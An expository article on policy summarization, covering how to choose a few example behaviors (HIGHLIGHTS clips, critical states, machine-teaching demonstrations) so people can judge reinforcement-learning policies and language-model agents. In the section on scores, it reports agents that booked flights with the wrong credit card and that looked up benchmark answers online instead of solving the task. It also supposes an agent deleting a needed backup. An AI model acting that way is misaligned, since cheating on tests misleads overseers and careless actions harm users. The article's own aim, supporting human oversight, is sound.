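# Choosing which example behaviors to show people so they can judge an AI policy

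## What a reviewer has to decide, and why a few examples must do

In reinforcement learning and robotics, a policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation. Most policies are now encoded in neural networks, where nobody can simply read them, but people still have to judge them. A company decides whether to send a delivery robot out onto the sidewalk, a clinic chooses between two programs that recommend treatments, and a passenger in a self-driving car decides when to take the wheel. People usually judge a policy by watching it act. Nobody can watch it in every situation, so a person or program has to pick a few examples, which researchers call a summary of the policy. A reviewer looks at the summary and reaches a verdict that depends partly on which examples it includes.

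### A delivery robot and some mud

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a robot that carries packages across a grid. Some squares are muddy, and some layouts include a recharging station. A state is the robot's situation at one moment, which includes its position and the locations of the mud, the station and the destination. In each state the robot can take one of a few actions, such as moving to a neighboring square. The designers define the task by giving each action a numerical reward, with −1 for every step, −3 for driving through mud and +3.5 for recharging. A trajectory is a run of consecutive states and the actions taken in them. Training aims to produce a policy whose trajectories collect as much total reward as possible.

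The robot is directly in front of a mud square, and its destination is four squares straight ahead. Driving straight takes four steps and crosses the mud once, for a total of −7. Going round takes two extra steps but avoids the mud, for a total of −6. These totals are Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward expected from taking that action and then following the policy. Many definitions also give later rewards less weight, but this example ignores that. The robot takes the action with the highest Q-value, so it goes round. If a wall lengthens the way round to four extra steps, the detour totals −8 and the robot drives through the mud.

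When the robot is on clean ground and its destination is two squares up and two across, moving up and moving across have the same Q-value, so a reviewer learns little from which one it picks. A critical state is one in which some actions are much better than others. A car on a highway is in a critical state when the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, because what the car does next matters a great deal. If there are no other vehicles nearby, it hardly matters whether the car drifts a little to the left.

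The same vocabulary fits agents built on language models. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) defines a rollout as the record of one episode, which typically includes what the agent observed, what it wrote, which tools it called and the state of its environment after each step. This is a trajectory, and a reviewer reads it as a transcript. However, language-model agents seldom come with Q-values, so a method that ranks situations by Q-values can't be applied to them unchanged.

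### How little a reviewer sees

Even the robot's toy world has too many states to inspect one by one. An eight-by-eight grid in which each square is either muddy or clean has 2^64 layouts, about 18 billion billion, not counting the robot's possible positions.

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, worked with programs that play a version of Pac-Man and showed people five 40-state clips of each, so 200 states represented the whole policy. They did not show full recordings because much of any run is dull (their example is a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour), and viewers may give up or stop paying attention and miss important moments. They used clips instead of single frames because one second of a car's driving means very little without what came before and after.

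The disproportion is worse with language-model agents. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) present software for reading long transcripts and try it on a single run, in which an agent had to turn a research brief into a finished machine-learning paper. The run contained almost 13 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with 554 tool calls by the main agent and 79 delegations to sub-agents. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 650 hours to read it all. Pilditch and colleagues call this a "human attention bottleneck", since reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion to the transcripts. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) collected 21,730 agent runs with 2.5 billion tokens of logs, and used a language model to help search the logs of four of their nine benchmarks. Such software does part of the choosing, but someone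 still has to read the passages it finds, and the reviewer still depends on which passages are chosen.

### Why a score is not enough

A reviewer needs examples because an overall statistic doesn't show where a policy fails. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) describes a passenger who hears that an autonomous car has driven more than a million miles without causing an accident, but who doesn't know which situations the car still can't handle. If one of them comes up and she expects the car to handle it, it may be too late to recover.

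Their own experiment shows, on a small scale, how an average can hide the failures a reviewer would most want to know about. They trained two policies to steer a simulated car through highway traffic, one for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The longer-trained policy crashed once per 700 timesteps on average and the other once per 640, a difference of less than a tenth. Yet the less-trained policy failed in a few simple traffic scenarios that the other had learned to get through. The averages were close partly because the simulated car could steer but not brake and kept running up on slower traffic, so both policies had many crashes that no steering could have avoided.

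Scores for language-model agents have the same weakness and some of their own. Kapoor and colleagues went through agents' logs and found some that used the wrong credit card to book flights and others that looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. Masters and colleagues reanalyzed the published records of a tool-safety benchmark called GAP and found forbidden tool calls in 20.6% of the responses it had certified as safe. They also audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluation, and none reported how many runs had failed, crashed or dropped out alongside its headline score. Scores can also depend on hidden choices. The same language model scored 63.7 on a standard knowledge test under one evaluation program and 48.8 under another.

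Reviewers still need scores, because five clips are too few to establish how often a car crashes. A careful count can establish that, but it doesn't show where the crashes happen or what the policy does in situations that matter to the person affected by it.

### The verdicts

*Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) lists reasons people need to understand a policy: to choose between systems, work alongside one, decide how much autonomy it should have, or approve its strategy. For a reviewer looking at examples, it helps to break these tasks into separate judgments that someone could mark right or wrong.

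One decision is whether to deploy the policy. An engineer certifying the delivery robot has to judge whether it acceptably balances speed against difficult ground, and a single bad mistake in an important situation may be enough to reject it.

A reviewer choosing between two policies has to judge which is better. Amir and Amir asked people which of two Pac-Man programs should play on their behalf and paid them ten cents for each correct choice, meaning the program with the higher average game score. Outside games, reviewers often have no such measure. Amitai and Amir (2021) point out in *I Don't Think So* that some buyers want the most cautious self-driving car available while others will give up a little caution for speed, so the reviewer needs to see how the cars differ before she can apply her own preference.

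A reviewer may also have to predict what the policy will do next. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019), people studied a summary and then predicted nine actions in states they had not seen. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) write in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that such predictions are easy to check but can be easy to guess, and that they are a limited test of understanding when a task takes thousands of actions. They suggest also asking people to pick the policy's goal from a list. This tests whether people understand the policy's behavior over a longer period, but researchers must train a separate policy for each goal.

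A supervisor has to decide when to take over from the policy. She might interfere when it is handling the situation, or trust it when it isn't. Huang and colleagues argue that she should step in when a state seems critical to her and the policy has shown no sign of treating such states as critical, and hold back when she has already seen it act correctly in a similar state.

The last verdict is an estimate of how often the policy fails. Unlike the others, it requires the reviewer to know how common each kind of situation is, which clips picked for being interesting can't show.

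People can reach different verdicts from the same examples. Huang and colleagues imagine a car whose policy treats stopping as critical in three situations: at a red light, for a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and at an empty crosswalk. One person sees the car stop at the empty crosswalk and refuses to ride in it. Another is willing to ride, but notices that no example shows a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and prepares to take control if that happens.

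### Why good examples for one verdict can be poor for another

Suppose a reviewer sees two demonstrations from the robot. In one, it takes a two-step detour around mud. In the other, the detour would take four steps, and it drives straight through. A careful reviewer can work out that avoiding mud is worth between two and four steps to this robot, and she needs little more to predict its path through a new muddy layout.

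She might also have to choose between this robot and a second one whose rewards are the same except that recharging brings 1 instead of 3.5. The second robot would produce the same two demonstrations, because neither layout has a station. One layout with a station that adds two steps to the route is enough to tell them apart. The original robot would make the detour because it gains 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, while the second would drive past because it would lose 1. None of these demonstrations would show her how often the robot arrives late in a wet month.

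Amitai and Amir point out that when summaries are built separately for each policy, two good policies will often have similar summaries because they rate the same states as most important and act alike in them, however much they differ elsewhere. Gyevnar and Towers similarly argue that an explanation that helps a researcher debug faulty behavior may not help an ordinary user trust the AI the right amount.

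So far this is mostly argument, but an experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that the conflict can arise even within a single verdict. They chose demonstrations using a model of what the viewer already believed about the robot, then asked people to predict the robot's path in new layouts. Compared with selection that ignored those beliefs, the method improved predictions on difficult tests but worsened them on easy ones.

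### The selection problem

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers developed the idea of letting an algorithm choose the examples. Lage and colleagues describe two approaches that developed in parallel. The first, used in the 2018 papers on HIGHLIGHTS and on critical states, picks states by rules of thumb, such as how much the action matters in a state and how different the states are from one another. The second is machine teaching, which chooses the examples from which a given learner will infer a target most accurately or with the least effort. In 2017 a group at Berkeley used it to pick demonstrations from which a person could infer a robot's objective. Amir and Amir compared their summaries to the highlight videos that sports scouts prepare, except that scouting videos tend to leave out failures. A position paper by Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne then presented "strategy summarization" as a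 separate field, which has stayed small. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and includes 29 on summarizing policies, two of which compare one policy with another.

With the verdict made explicit, the problem looks like this. Take the recorded runs of a policy and let D be the set of all stretches of l consecutive states in them, each with its actions. Fix a verdict v. For any set T of stretches, let A_v(T) be the accuracy of that verdict among reviewers who have seen T: the share who choose the better policy, say, or the share of next actions they predict correctly. Then

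choose T ⊂ D, with |T| = k, so that A_v(T) is as large as possible.

In the Pac-Man study, k was 5 and l was 40. The budget k stands for the reviewer's time and patience. Amir and colleagues also describe the reverse problem of finding the smallest summary that meets some guarantee, such as covering the range of possible states.

Nobody can solve the problem as written, because measuring A_v(T) requires showing T to people, and a thousand candidate clips yield about eight trillion sets of five. Every practical method therefore maximizes a substitute that a computer can calculate. Amitai and Amir write the substitute as an importance function that scores each trajectory, and the summary consists of the k trajectories with the highest scores. Lage and colleagues replace the reviewer with a computational model M that reconstructs a policy from T. The algorithm looks for the k state-action pairs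 that bring the reconstruction closest to the true policy.

Such a substitute works only if it rises and falls with the accuracy of real reviewers, and it may not. Lage and colleagues built one summary for a model that copies actions from similar states and another for a model that first infers the policy's goals. In a simulated HIV-treatment task, where most people reported going by similarity, people predicted correctly 45% of the time with the summary built for copying and 33% with the other, compared with 25% expected from guessing. In a grid world, they did about equally well with the two summaries, at 38% and 37%.

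The substitutes in use rely on a handful of criteria, each of which would fill the five slots differently. Selecting by importance would favor the square in front of the mud over open ground. Selecting by informativeness about the objective would favor the pair of detours that shows how heavily the objective penalizes mud, and selecting by difference from a rival policy would favor the layout with the charging station. A search for failures would turn up the one run in which the robot got stuck. Selecting by frequency would give most of the slots to uneventful deliveries over dry ground, since that is what the robot does nearly all day, and selecting for diversity would rule out five versions of the same puddle. Using a slot for one criterion leaves fewer for the others. The selection can also mislead reviewers. Amir and Amir noticed that participants sometimes justified their choice by a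 specific event in a clip, and warned that people can give such events too much or too little weight unless the summary also conveys how likely they are. If the stuck robot takes one slot of five, a reviewer may well conclude that it gets stuck one time in five.

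## Showing the situations where the choice of action matters most

HIGHLIGHTS and the critical-states method, both from 2018, summarize a policy by showing what it does in important states, where a wrong action would lead to a much worse outcome. The importance measure in HIGHLIGHTS came from work on programs that teach other programs, where the teacher can give only a limited number of hints and has to choose when they would help most.

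### Four ways to score a state

Amir and Amir score a state by the gap between the best and the worst action available in it:

I(s) = max_a Q(s,a) − min_a Q(s,a)

Here Q(s,a) is the Q-value of action a in state s. Huang and colleagues compare the best action with the average one:

I(s) = max_a Q(s,a) − (1/|A|) Σ_a Q(s,a)

where |A| is the number of actions. This is what the policy would lose on average by acting at random once and then carrying on as usual. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, used the gap between the best action and the second best.

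The fourth measure needs no Q-values. Many policies choose actions with some randomness, and Huang and colleagues also propose looking at how random the choice is, using its entropy:

H(s) = −Σ_a π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. Entropy is zero if the policy always does the same thing and highest if every action is equally likely. Low entropy therefore marks a critical state.

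These measures can give very different results. The table shows scores for three states with four actions each. The entropy column is for a policy that takes each action with probability proportional to e^Q.

| State | Q-values | Best − worst | Best − average | Best − second best | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 9, 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.16 |
| B | 10, 10, 10, 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.10 |
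| C | 10, 4, 4, 4 | 6 | 4.5 | 6 | 0.05 |

State B has one disastrous action and three equally good ones. In state C, only one action is right. Best-minus-worst ranks B first. Best-minus-average and entropy rank C first, and best-minus-second-best ranks B last, behind state A, where very little is at stake. A reviewer who fears a catastrophe will want to see B, but she learns more about the policy's skill from C, because a policy that acted at random would still choose a good action in B three times out of four.

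The right measure also depends on which actions are possible. Amir and Amir warn that best-minus-worst may make no sense when there are many actions, since the worst may be one the policy would never consider. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which used a later version of Pac-Man. The game accepts nine actions but converts the four diagonal moves into ordinary ones. The programs often ignored these redundant moves, which always had low Q-values, so the researchers switched to best-minus-second-best. In the critical-states study, the car could adjust its steering by any amount within a range, which the researchers divided into 200 possible actions to compute critical states. Best-minus-second-best wouldn't work there, because neighboring actions have almost the same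 value and the difference would be close to zero even in an emergency.

A policy's entropy depends on how it was trained. A policy trained only to collect reward may take one fixed action in every state, so every state would count as critical. Huang and colleagues avoided this by training their policies to act as randomly as they could without losing much reward, so the policies acted randomly only where the choice hardly mattered. But the researchers still found Q-values more reliable, because a policy can exploit quirks of its simulator to raise its entropy. For example, if the simulator cuts off all extreme steering commands at the same limit, a policy can spread its choices over many commands that have the same effect. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) relies on entropy because its method produces no Q-values.

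### From scores to a set of clips

HIGHLIGHTS builds its summary while the policy is running. With the settings from the Pac-Man study, it works like this:

1. Run the program for 50 games, always keeping the latest 40 states and actions in memory.
2. At each step, compute the importance of the current state.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, add this state. If it is full, find the clip with the lowest importance and replace it if the new state scores higher.
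4. After adding a state, play ten more steps and save the 40 states in memory as the clip. The viewer sees 29 states of lead-up, the important state itself and ten states of aftermath.
5. Consider no new state until about 50 steps after the one just added, so that clips don't overlap.

Amir and Amir chose a single pass because it saves time and memory, but a fairly important state can then exclude a much more important one that comes 30 steps later. The algorithm could also work from saved recordings, which would let it pick the more important of the two.

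A bigger problem is repetition, since the five most important states may all be narrow escapes from ghosts. In step 3, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV instead finds the state in the summary most similar to the new one and replaces it if the new one is more important. Suppose the summary holds four ghost escapes, with importance 90, 85, 80 and 75, and one clip of Pac-Man eating a power pellet, with importance 30. If a new ghost escape scores 82, HIGHLIGHTS would replace the pellet clip. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would keep the pellet clip and compare the new escape with the most similar one, perhaps the escape that scored 80, which it would then replace.

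This requires a measure of how similar two states are, such as the distance between their lists of features. The algorithm also gives no extra weight to novelty. It compares even a completely new kind of situation with its nearest match, however distant, and rejects the new one if it scores lower.

Huang and colleagues used clustering to reduce repetition. They ran each driving policy for 10,000 timesteps, kept the 1,000 states that scored as most critical, grouped them into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each. They judged similarity by the output of the network's last hidden layer, which is its internal description of a state just before it produces an action. Nobody has to define similarity by hand, but the clusters depend on the distinctions the network has learned. If the network hardly distinguishes a cyclist from a parked car, the two may end up in one cluster,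 and the reviewer will see only one of them.

### Did people choose better Pac-Man players?

Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS on three programs that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average, so they knew which program in each pair was better. They hid the running score from viewers. In the first experiment, 40 people compared the programs using HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips, and the first clips each program produced. The first clips represent what a reviewer would see if she watched until she ran out of time.

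The odds of choosing the better program were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. If half of the viewers were right with random clips, for example, about 70% would be right with HIGHLIGHTS. The researchers consider the 2.38 ratio a small effect. When they looked at each pair of programs separately, the advantage over random clips was significant only for the 400-game program against the 2,000-game one.

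Clips from the start of the game hurt viewers' judgments most when they compared the weakest program with the strongest, which should have been the easiest choice. Viewers often called the strongest program's play risky, and one predicted that it would soon be killed. Amir and Amir suspect that it took more risks early in the game. Watching a policy for a while from the start samples only openings, so it can give a biased view of the policy.

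In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips again (odds ratio 3.06), and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat them by more (5.15). HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than plain HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest pair, the two weaker programs (odds ratio 4.2), but the difference wasn't significant on the other pairs. People explaining their choices on the hardest pair often mentioned that the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of the weakest program showed Pac-Man getting eaten, which led them to the right answer. But only the random clips seem to have varied from viewer to viewer, so much of this advantage may come from a single clip of Pac-Man dying.

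People were not more confident when they were more accurate. In the first experiment, they did better on the middle pair with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no surer of their answers, and in the second they were again more accurate but no more confident. Amir and Amir's explanation is that viewers of a short summary don't know what it leaves out and may assume they have seen enough. If so, a reviewer's confidence is a poor indication of whether her summary was good.

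Later studies partly confirm these results. Huber and colleagues adapted HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to programs that play Pac-Man with deep neural networks. People compared programs and described their strategies better with its summaries than with clips of likely situations. Adding heat maps of what influenced each action helped little.

Septon and colleagues then asked people to work out what each policy prioritized, for example speed or staying in the right-hand lane. After screening, 159 participants remained for Pac-Man and 127 for a highway simulator. Seeing important states helped people more than seeing frequent ones in Pac-Man, but not on the highway. For one highway policy, which earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people got 26% of the comparisons right with important states and 18% with frequent ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers call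 the contribution of HIGHLIGHTS "fairly limited" and suggest that the highway allowed too few distinct behaviors. Another possible reason is that the two tests used different selection rules. The Pac-Man clips came from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with best-minus-second-best, and the highway clips from best-minus-worst. In both games, charts that split Q-values into the parts due to each kind of reward helped people more than the choice of states did.

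### Did people know when to take over?

Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether critical states help a person decide when to trust a policy and when to take control from it. They began with Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. They built five sets of critical states by hand, each with at most one error, and showed each set to a different group of participants. One set was correct. Another left out the moments when the paddle must move up immediately to reach the ball. Two included moments that weren't critical, and one showed the paddle making the wrong move. A sixth group saw no examples and was told only that the policy wins 95% of the time.

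The 72 participants reacted strongly to the wrong move. They trusted that policy less, were less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help. Missing critical states and false ones did not significantly lower trust. People who saw them tended to take control more often, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). With about a dozen people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Almost half of those who saw the correct set still took control unnecessarily at a critical moment, although they had watched the policy handle a similar one well.

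The main study used the two driving policies described earlier, which had similar crash rates although the weaker, less-trained one failed in some simple traffic situations. Each of the 60 participants saw critical states, random states or a one-minute recording. Those who saw critical states tended to rate the better policy higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. When asked whether they would take control in particular situations, however, they said they would take over from the weaker policy significantly more often than from the better one (p = 0.001). Neither of the other groups made this distinction.

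However, the group shown critical states was also less inclined than the other two groups to take control from either policy. Huang and colleagues present this as a gain in trust, and for the better policy it may well be one. But the weaker policy fails in at least two of the seven critical situations on the questionnaire, and a reviewer who is more willing to leave it in control there is worse off. Seeing critical states seems to have helped people tell the policies apart, but also to have made both look more dependable.

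### Dangers the policy's own values miss

The main weakness of both methods is that they take their Q-values from the policy they are supposed to help people judge. If that policy has learned nothing about a danger, the methods will not flag it.

Suppose the delivery robot comes to a flight of steps, which it never encountered in training. Its learned Q-values are −7 for rolling straight on and −8 for going round, so it drives toward the steps. Rolling on would actually wreck the robot, and its true value is −60. The real gap between the two options is therefore 52, which would put this state at the top of the summary. But HIGHLIGHTS uses the learned Q-values, so it computes a gap of 1 and leaves the state out.

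Amir and Amir acknowledge that a low-quality policy may not identify the states that people consider important. This may have affected their own results, since viewers rated HIGHLIGHTS clips as significantly more helpful than random ones only for the best program. The researchers suggest that the less-trained programs had less accurate Q-values and so produced worse summaries, but also note that weak programs have fewer skills to show. If inaccurate values are the cause, the summaries are least reliable for the policies that most need checking.

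Exaggerated dangers are easier to catch. A policy that wrongly treats an empty stretch of road as an emergency will give that state a high score, so the reviewer will see it. Two of the critical states from the weaker driving policy were false alarms like this. The method is therefore best at exposing the type of error that Huang and colleagues consider least serious.

Huang and colleagues respond to the blind spot by treating a gap in the summary as a clue. If none of the ten clips shows the car stopping at a red light, they say, a reviewer should refuse to deploy it or be ready to take over. But she can't tell whether the policy undervalues stopping, the light fell into the same cluster as a more critical state, or no light came up in 10,000 timesteps. Even in Pong, where there is very little to track, people who saw a set with a gap did not trust the policy significantly less. Huang and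 colleagues acknowledge that the approach places a heavy burden on the user.

A more promising response is to take the values from another source. Amir and Amir suggest pooling the importance scores of several policies, so that a state counts as important if the other policies' scores indicate danger there. They did not test this, and policies trained in the same simulator might all lack the same experience. For example, if the simulator has only flat ground, no robot trained in it will have learned to handle steps.

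The values could also come from a better policy. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) defines critical states as those where changing the policy would improve performance most, and finds them using either a known correct policy or an updated version of the original. In a key-fetching task, the scores from the updated policy peaked in the same places as those from the correct one. One peak was a state that became critical because of flaws in the original policy, which is what a reviewer would want to see. However, the work is about training, and nobody had to judge a policy from the states it found.

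Using outside values also doesn't help find situations that never occur in the recorded runs. If the robot never comes to any steps during its 50 simulated trips, there is no clip of it at steps to show people, even if importance is measured perfectly.

### Extreme moments and ordinary behavior

Even accurate importance scores favor extreme moments, which may reveal little about how a policy behaves the rest of the time. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied best-minus-worst to a Pac-Man program whose goal was to eat. In the states it identified as important, Pac-Man was right next to the food, where eating is worth far more than turning away. A viewer would see the last step of each successful trip and learn almost nothing about how the program got there. The paper concludes that important states are not necessarily good examples of what a policy is aiming for.

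One response is to score whole runs. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) averages a modified importance score over every step of a run, takes the highest-ranked runs, and picks the one with the best outcome. It then compares this run with alternatives that the policy could have followed. In a test with a two-part pendulum, some alternatives did better than the run picked by the older importance measure. But averaging can give a low score to a long, uneventful run that contains a single emergency, and choosing the run with the best outcome hides failures. The method may suit someone who wants to understand why a policy succeeds, but it is a bad way to choose examples for someone deciding whether to deploy the policy.

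Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, widened the criteria instead. They select states in four ways:

- by frequency, which gives the most and least common situations
- by certainty, meaning whether the policy nearly always does the same thing in a state or varies its actions
- by value, which gives states that are better or worse than everything that can follow directly
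- by sequence, which gives the likely path from a bad state to a good one

Frequency and certainty come from counts of what happened, so they can select a state whose danger the policy underestimates. The value criterion still depends on the policy's own estimates.

They tested these criteria with Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping on logs. One policy played well. Another saw cars from too far away and was overcautious. The third was trained with an enormous penalty for falling into the river, and it never entered the water. It lost all 6,000 lives in 2,000 test games, 3,604 of them to cars and the rest by running out of time. The researchers recruited 82 people, who believed they were watching human players, and kept the answers of 77.

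Each participant saw several kinds of summary and judged how far each player could get in the game and how much help it needed. The table shows the error in the participants' view of the three players' relative performance, from 0 (a perfect match with the truth) to 1.

| What the clips showed | Reaching advanced levels | Needing help |
|---|---|---|
| Common situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
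| Common and rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Best situations | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Worst situations | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Confident moments | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| One clip of each kind | 0.52 | 0.24 |

People who saw common situations judged very well which player would get furthest, but very poorly which one needed help. Rare situations had the opposite effect, and a mix of the two worked for both questions. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that showing only good or only bad moments misleads people. The table only partly supports this, because people who saw only confident moments did very well, although those clips gave them a badly wrong idea of where the overcautious player spent its time.

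A summary with one clip of every kind did poorly, and people felt least sure of their answers after seeing it. The researchers think the variety confused them. Variety helps only if viewers can tell what each clip is an example of. Half of the clips also showed rare or uncertain moments, which made the players look worse than they were.

No summary conveyed what was wrong with the player that avoided water. Its problem was that it would not jump onto a log, but people thought it needed practice everywhere. Its behavior was so monotonous that every criterion selected much the same examples.

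### What recent work has added

The 2018 experiments are still the founding evidence for showing people important states, and recent work has extended the idea more than retested it. Saulières counts 13 works that summarize a policy with sequences and 8 that use critical states, and finds that the latter define critical states differently. Some define them as states that had a large effect on training, which may not matter to someone reviewing the finished policy. *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline in a user study of written summaries. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) extends summaries to teams of agents. In its study, 20 people answered questions about coordination better with the new summaries than with a list of the team's three most frequent plans.

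The newest uses of critical states involve language-model agents, which usually lack Q-values. *CARL* (2025) instead measured how much the final reward varied when an agent chose its next action again several times from the same state. It used 294 states from a search agent's attempts at 70 question-answering tasks. The reward hardly varied in more than half of the states, but in around 10% its standard deviation was above 0.4. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the agent succeeded between 20% and 80% of the time in those states, depending on what it did next. So a long transcript may contain only a few steps that decide the outcome, which would make it easier to choose what to show.

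In the same experiment, states that mattered a lot had higher entropy than states that didn't, the opposite of what the entropy rule predicts. Huang and colleagues had trained their cars to act randomly when the choice was unimportant. This agent had no such training, so its randomness probably reflected uncertainty about difficult steps. Using low entropy to pick critical moments from its transcripts would mostly select routine ones.

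Resampling also relies on actual results, so a danger can show up even if the agent misjudges it. But the alternatives all come from the same agent, so if it makes the same mistake every time, the reward never varies and the state looks unimportant.

*Critical-State RL* (2026) redefines "critical state" for agents that use tools over many turns. It uses the term for a recurring type of situation, such as finding that a needed function is missing. The situation counts only if the environment or some other judge can label, within a few turns, how the agent handled it. The definition suits training, which needs quick feedback, but a reviewer who used it would miss slow failures, such as an agent deleting a backup that nobody needs until the following month.

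## Choosing demonstrations and tests that reveal a policy's objective

Clips of important states show what a policy does when a lot is at stake, but a reviewer may also have to predict what it will do in situations that nobody recorded. She can often do this if she knows the policy's objective. A passenger who knows that a self-driving car values safety far more than speed will expect it to brake and merge behind another car, even on a road where she has never seen it drive. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives this example and adds that the passenger only needs a feel for the trade-offs the car makes; she doesn't have to be able to write down its reward function. One way to build a summary is therefore to choose the examples that make those trade-offs easiest to infer.

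### Teaching as learning in reverse

Machine teaching reverses the usual learning problem by starting with a known model and finding examples that would teach it to a learner. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a threshold between 0 and 1, where numbers below the threshold are labeled negative and the rest positive. A learner who sees random labeled numbers needs about 1,000 to locate the threshold to within 0.001. If the learner can choose which numbers to ask about, around ten are enough, because each answer halves the remaining interval. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

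In general, the teacher looks for the set of examples D that minimizes

TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η · TeachingCost(D), where θ̂ = Learner(D).

Here θ̂ is what the learner concludes from D, the risk measures how wrong that conclusion is, and the cost might be the number of examples or the effort of understanding them. The number η sets the balance between the risk and the cost.

Examples that teach one learner well can mislead another. Suppose the teacher wants to convey the line y = 2x. A learner that uses ordinary least squares gets the correct slope from the single point (1, 2). Ridge regression pulls slopes toward zero, and with a penalty of 1 it gives a slope of 1 for the same point. The teacher could correct for this by showing the false point (1, 4). Someone who selects recordings of real behavior can't invent points, but the true point (10, 20) would give a slope of about 1.98. A teacher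 who knows the learner's bias can therefore compensate for it with a more extreme example, without showing anything false.

### What a demonstration rules out

To use machine teaching on reviewers, researchers need a model of how people learn from watching a policy. Most have modeled this learning as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior by assuming the behavior earns as much reward as possible. Engineers usually use this method to help robots learn people's goals, but here a person infers the robot's goals from its demonstrations.

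The usual assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of features. For the delivery robot, the features are the number of mud squares crossed, steps taken and recharges, with weights of −3, −1 and 3.5. The reviewer knows the features but not the weights. Let w be the list of weights and μ(ξ) the list of feature counts for a path ξ, so that the path's total reward is w·μ(ξ). If the robot always takes the best path, and it took ξ when it could have taken ξ′, then

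w·μ(ξ) ≥ w·μ(ξ′), and so w·(μ(ξ) − μ(ξ′)) ≥ 0.

The part in brackets is a list of known numbers, so the inequality restricts the weights to a half-space, meaning one side of a plane through the origin. Comparing the demonstration with several alternatives gives several half-spaces. The weights that lie in all of them make up the demonstration's behavioral equivalence class, which is the set of all reward functions under which the robot's behavior would still have been the best available.

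The table applies this to three demonstrations, ignoring recharging for now.

| Robot's path | Alternative | Difference (mud, steps) | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps, no mud | 4 steps, 1 mud square | (−1, +2) | Mud costs at least 2 steps |
| 4 steps, 1 mud square | 8 steps, no mud | (+1, −4) | Mud costs at most 4 steps |
| 4 steps, no mud | 6 steps, no mud | (0, −2) | Steps cost something |

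The first row gives −w_mud + 2w_step ≥ 0. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the robot's behavior, so we can set w_step to −1, and the inequality becomes w_mud ≤ −2. Likewise, the second row gives w_mud ≥ −4. The true value, −3, lies between the two. The third demonstration adds nothing about mud, and neither would an hour of driving over dry ground. It shows only that steps are penalized, which most reviewers would have assumed anyway.

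Whether "between two and four steps" is precise enough depends on the layouts the robot will face. On a grid, every detour adds an even number of steps, so any penalty between two and four gives the same predictions for a single mud square. But suppose the direct route crosses three mud squares and the detour adds eight steps. The real robot takes the detour because its penalty for three squares is nine steps, whereas a robot with a penalty of 2.5 steps per square would drive through the mud. This demonstration would raise the reviewer's lower limit on the penalty to 2⅔ steps.

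### Covering every constraint

The teacher therefore doesn't need to convey the exact weights. It is enough to narrow them down to the behavioral equivalence class of the whole policy, meaning all the weights under which its choices are best in every state. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called Set Cover Optimal Teaching, or SCOT:

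1. Compute the best policy for the known reward function, and the feature counts to expect after each possible action.
2. In every state, compare the best action with each of the others and write down the resulting half-space.
3. Remove redundant constraints. If mud costs at least two steps, there is no need to show that it costs at least one.
4. Run the policy from every starting state and note which of the remaining constraints each run reveals.
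5. Choose the run that reveals the most constraints not yet covered, and repeat until none are left.

Picking the best run at each step doesn't always produce the smallest set, but Brown and Niekum give an approximation guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. For greedy covering in general, this means the first k picks cover at least 63% as many constraints as the best k runs could.

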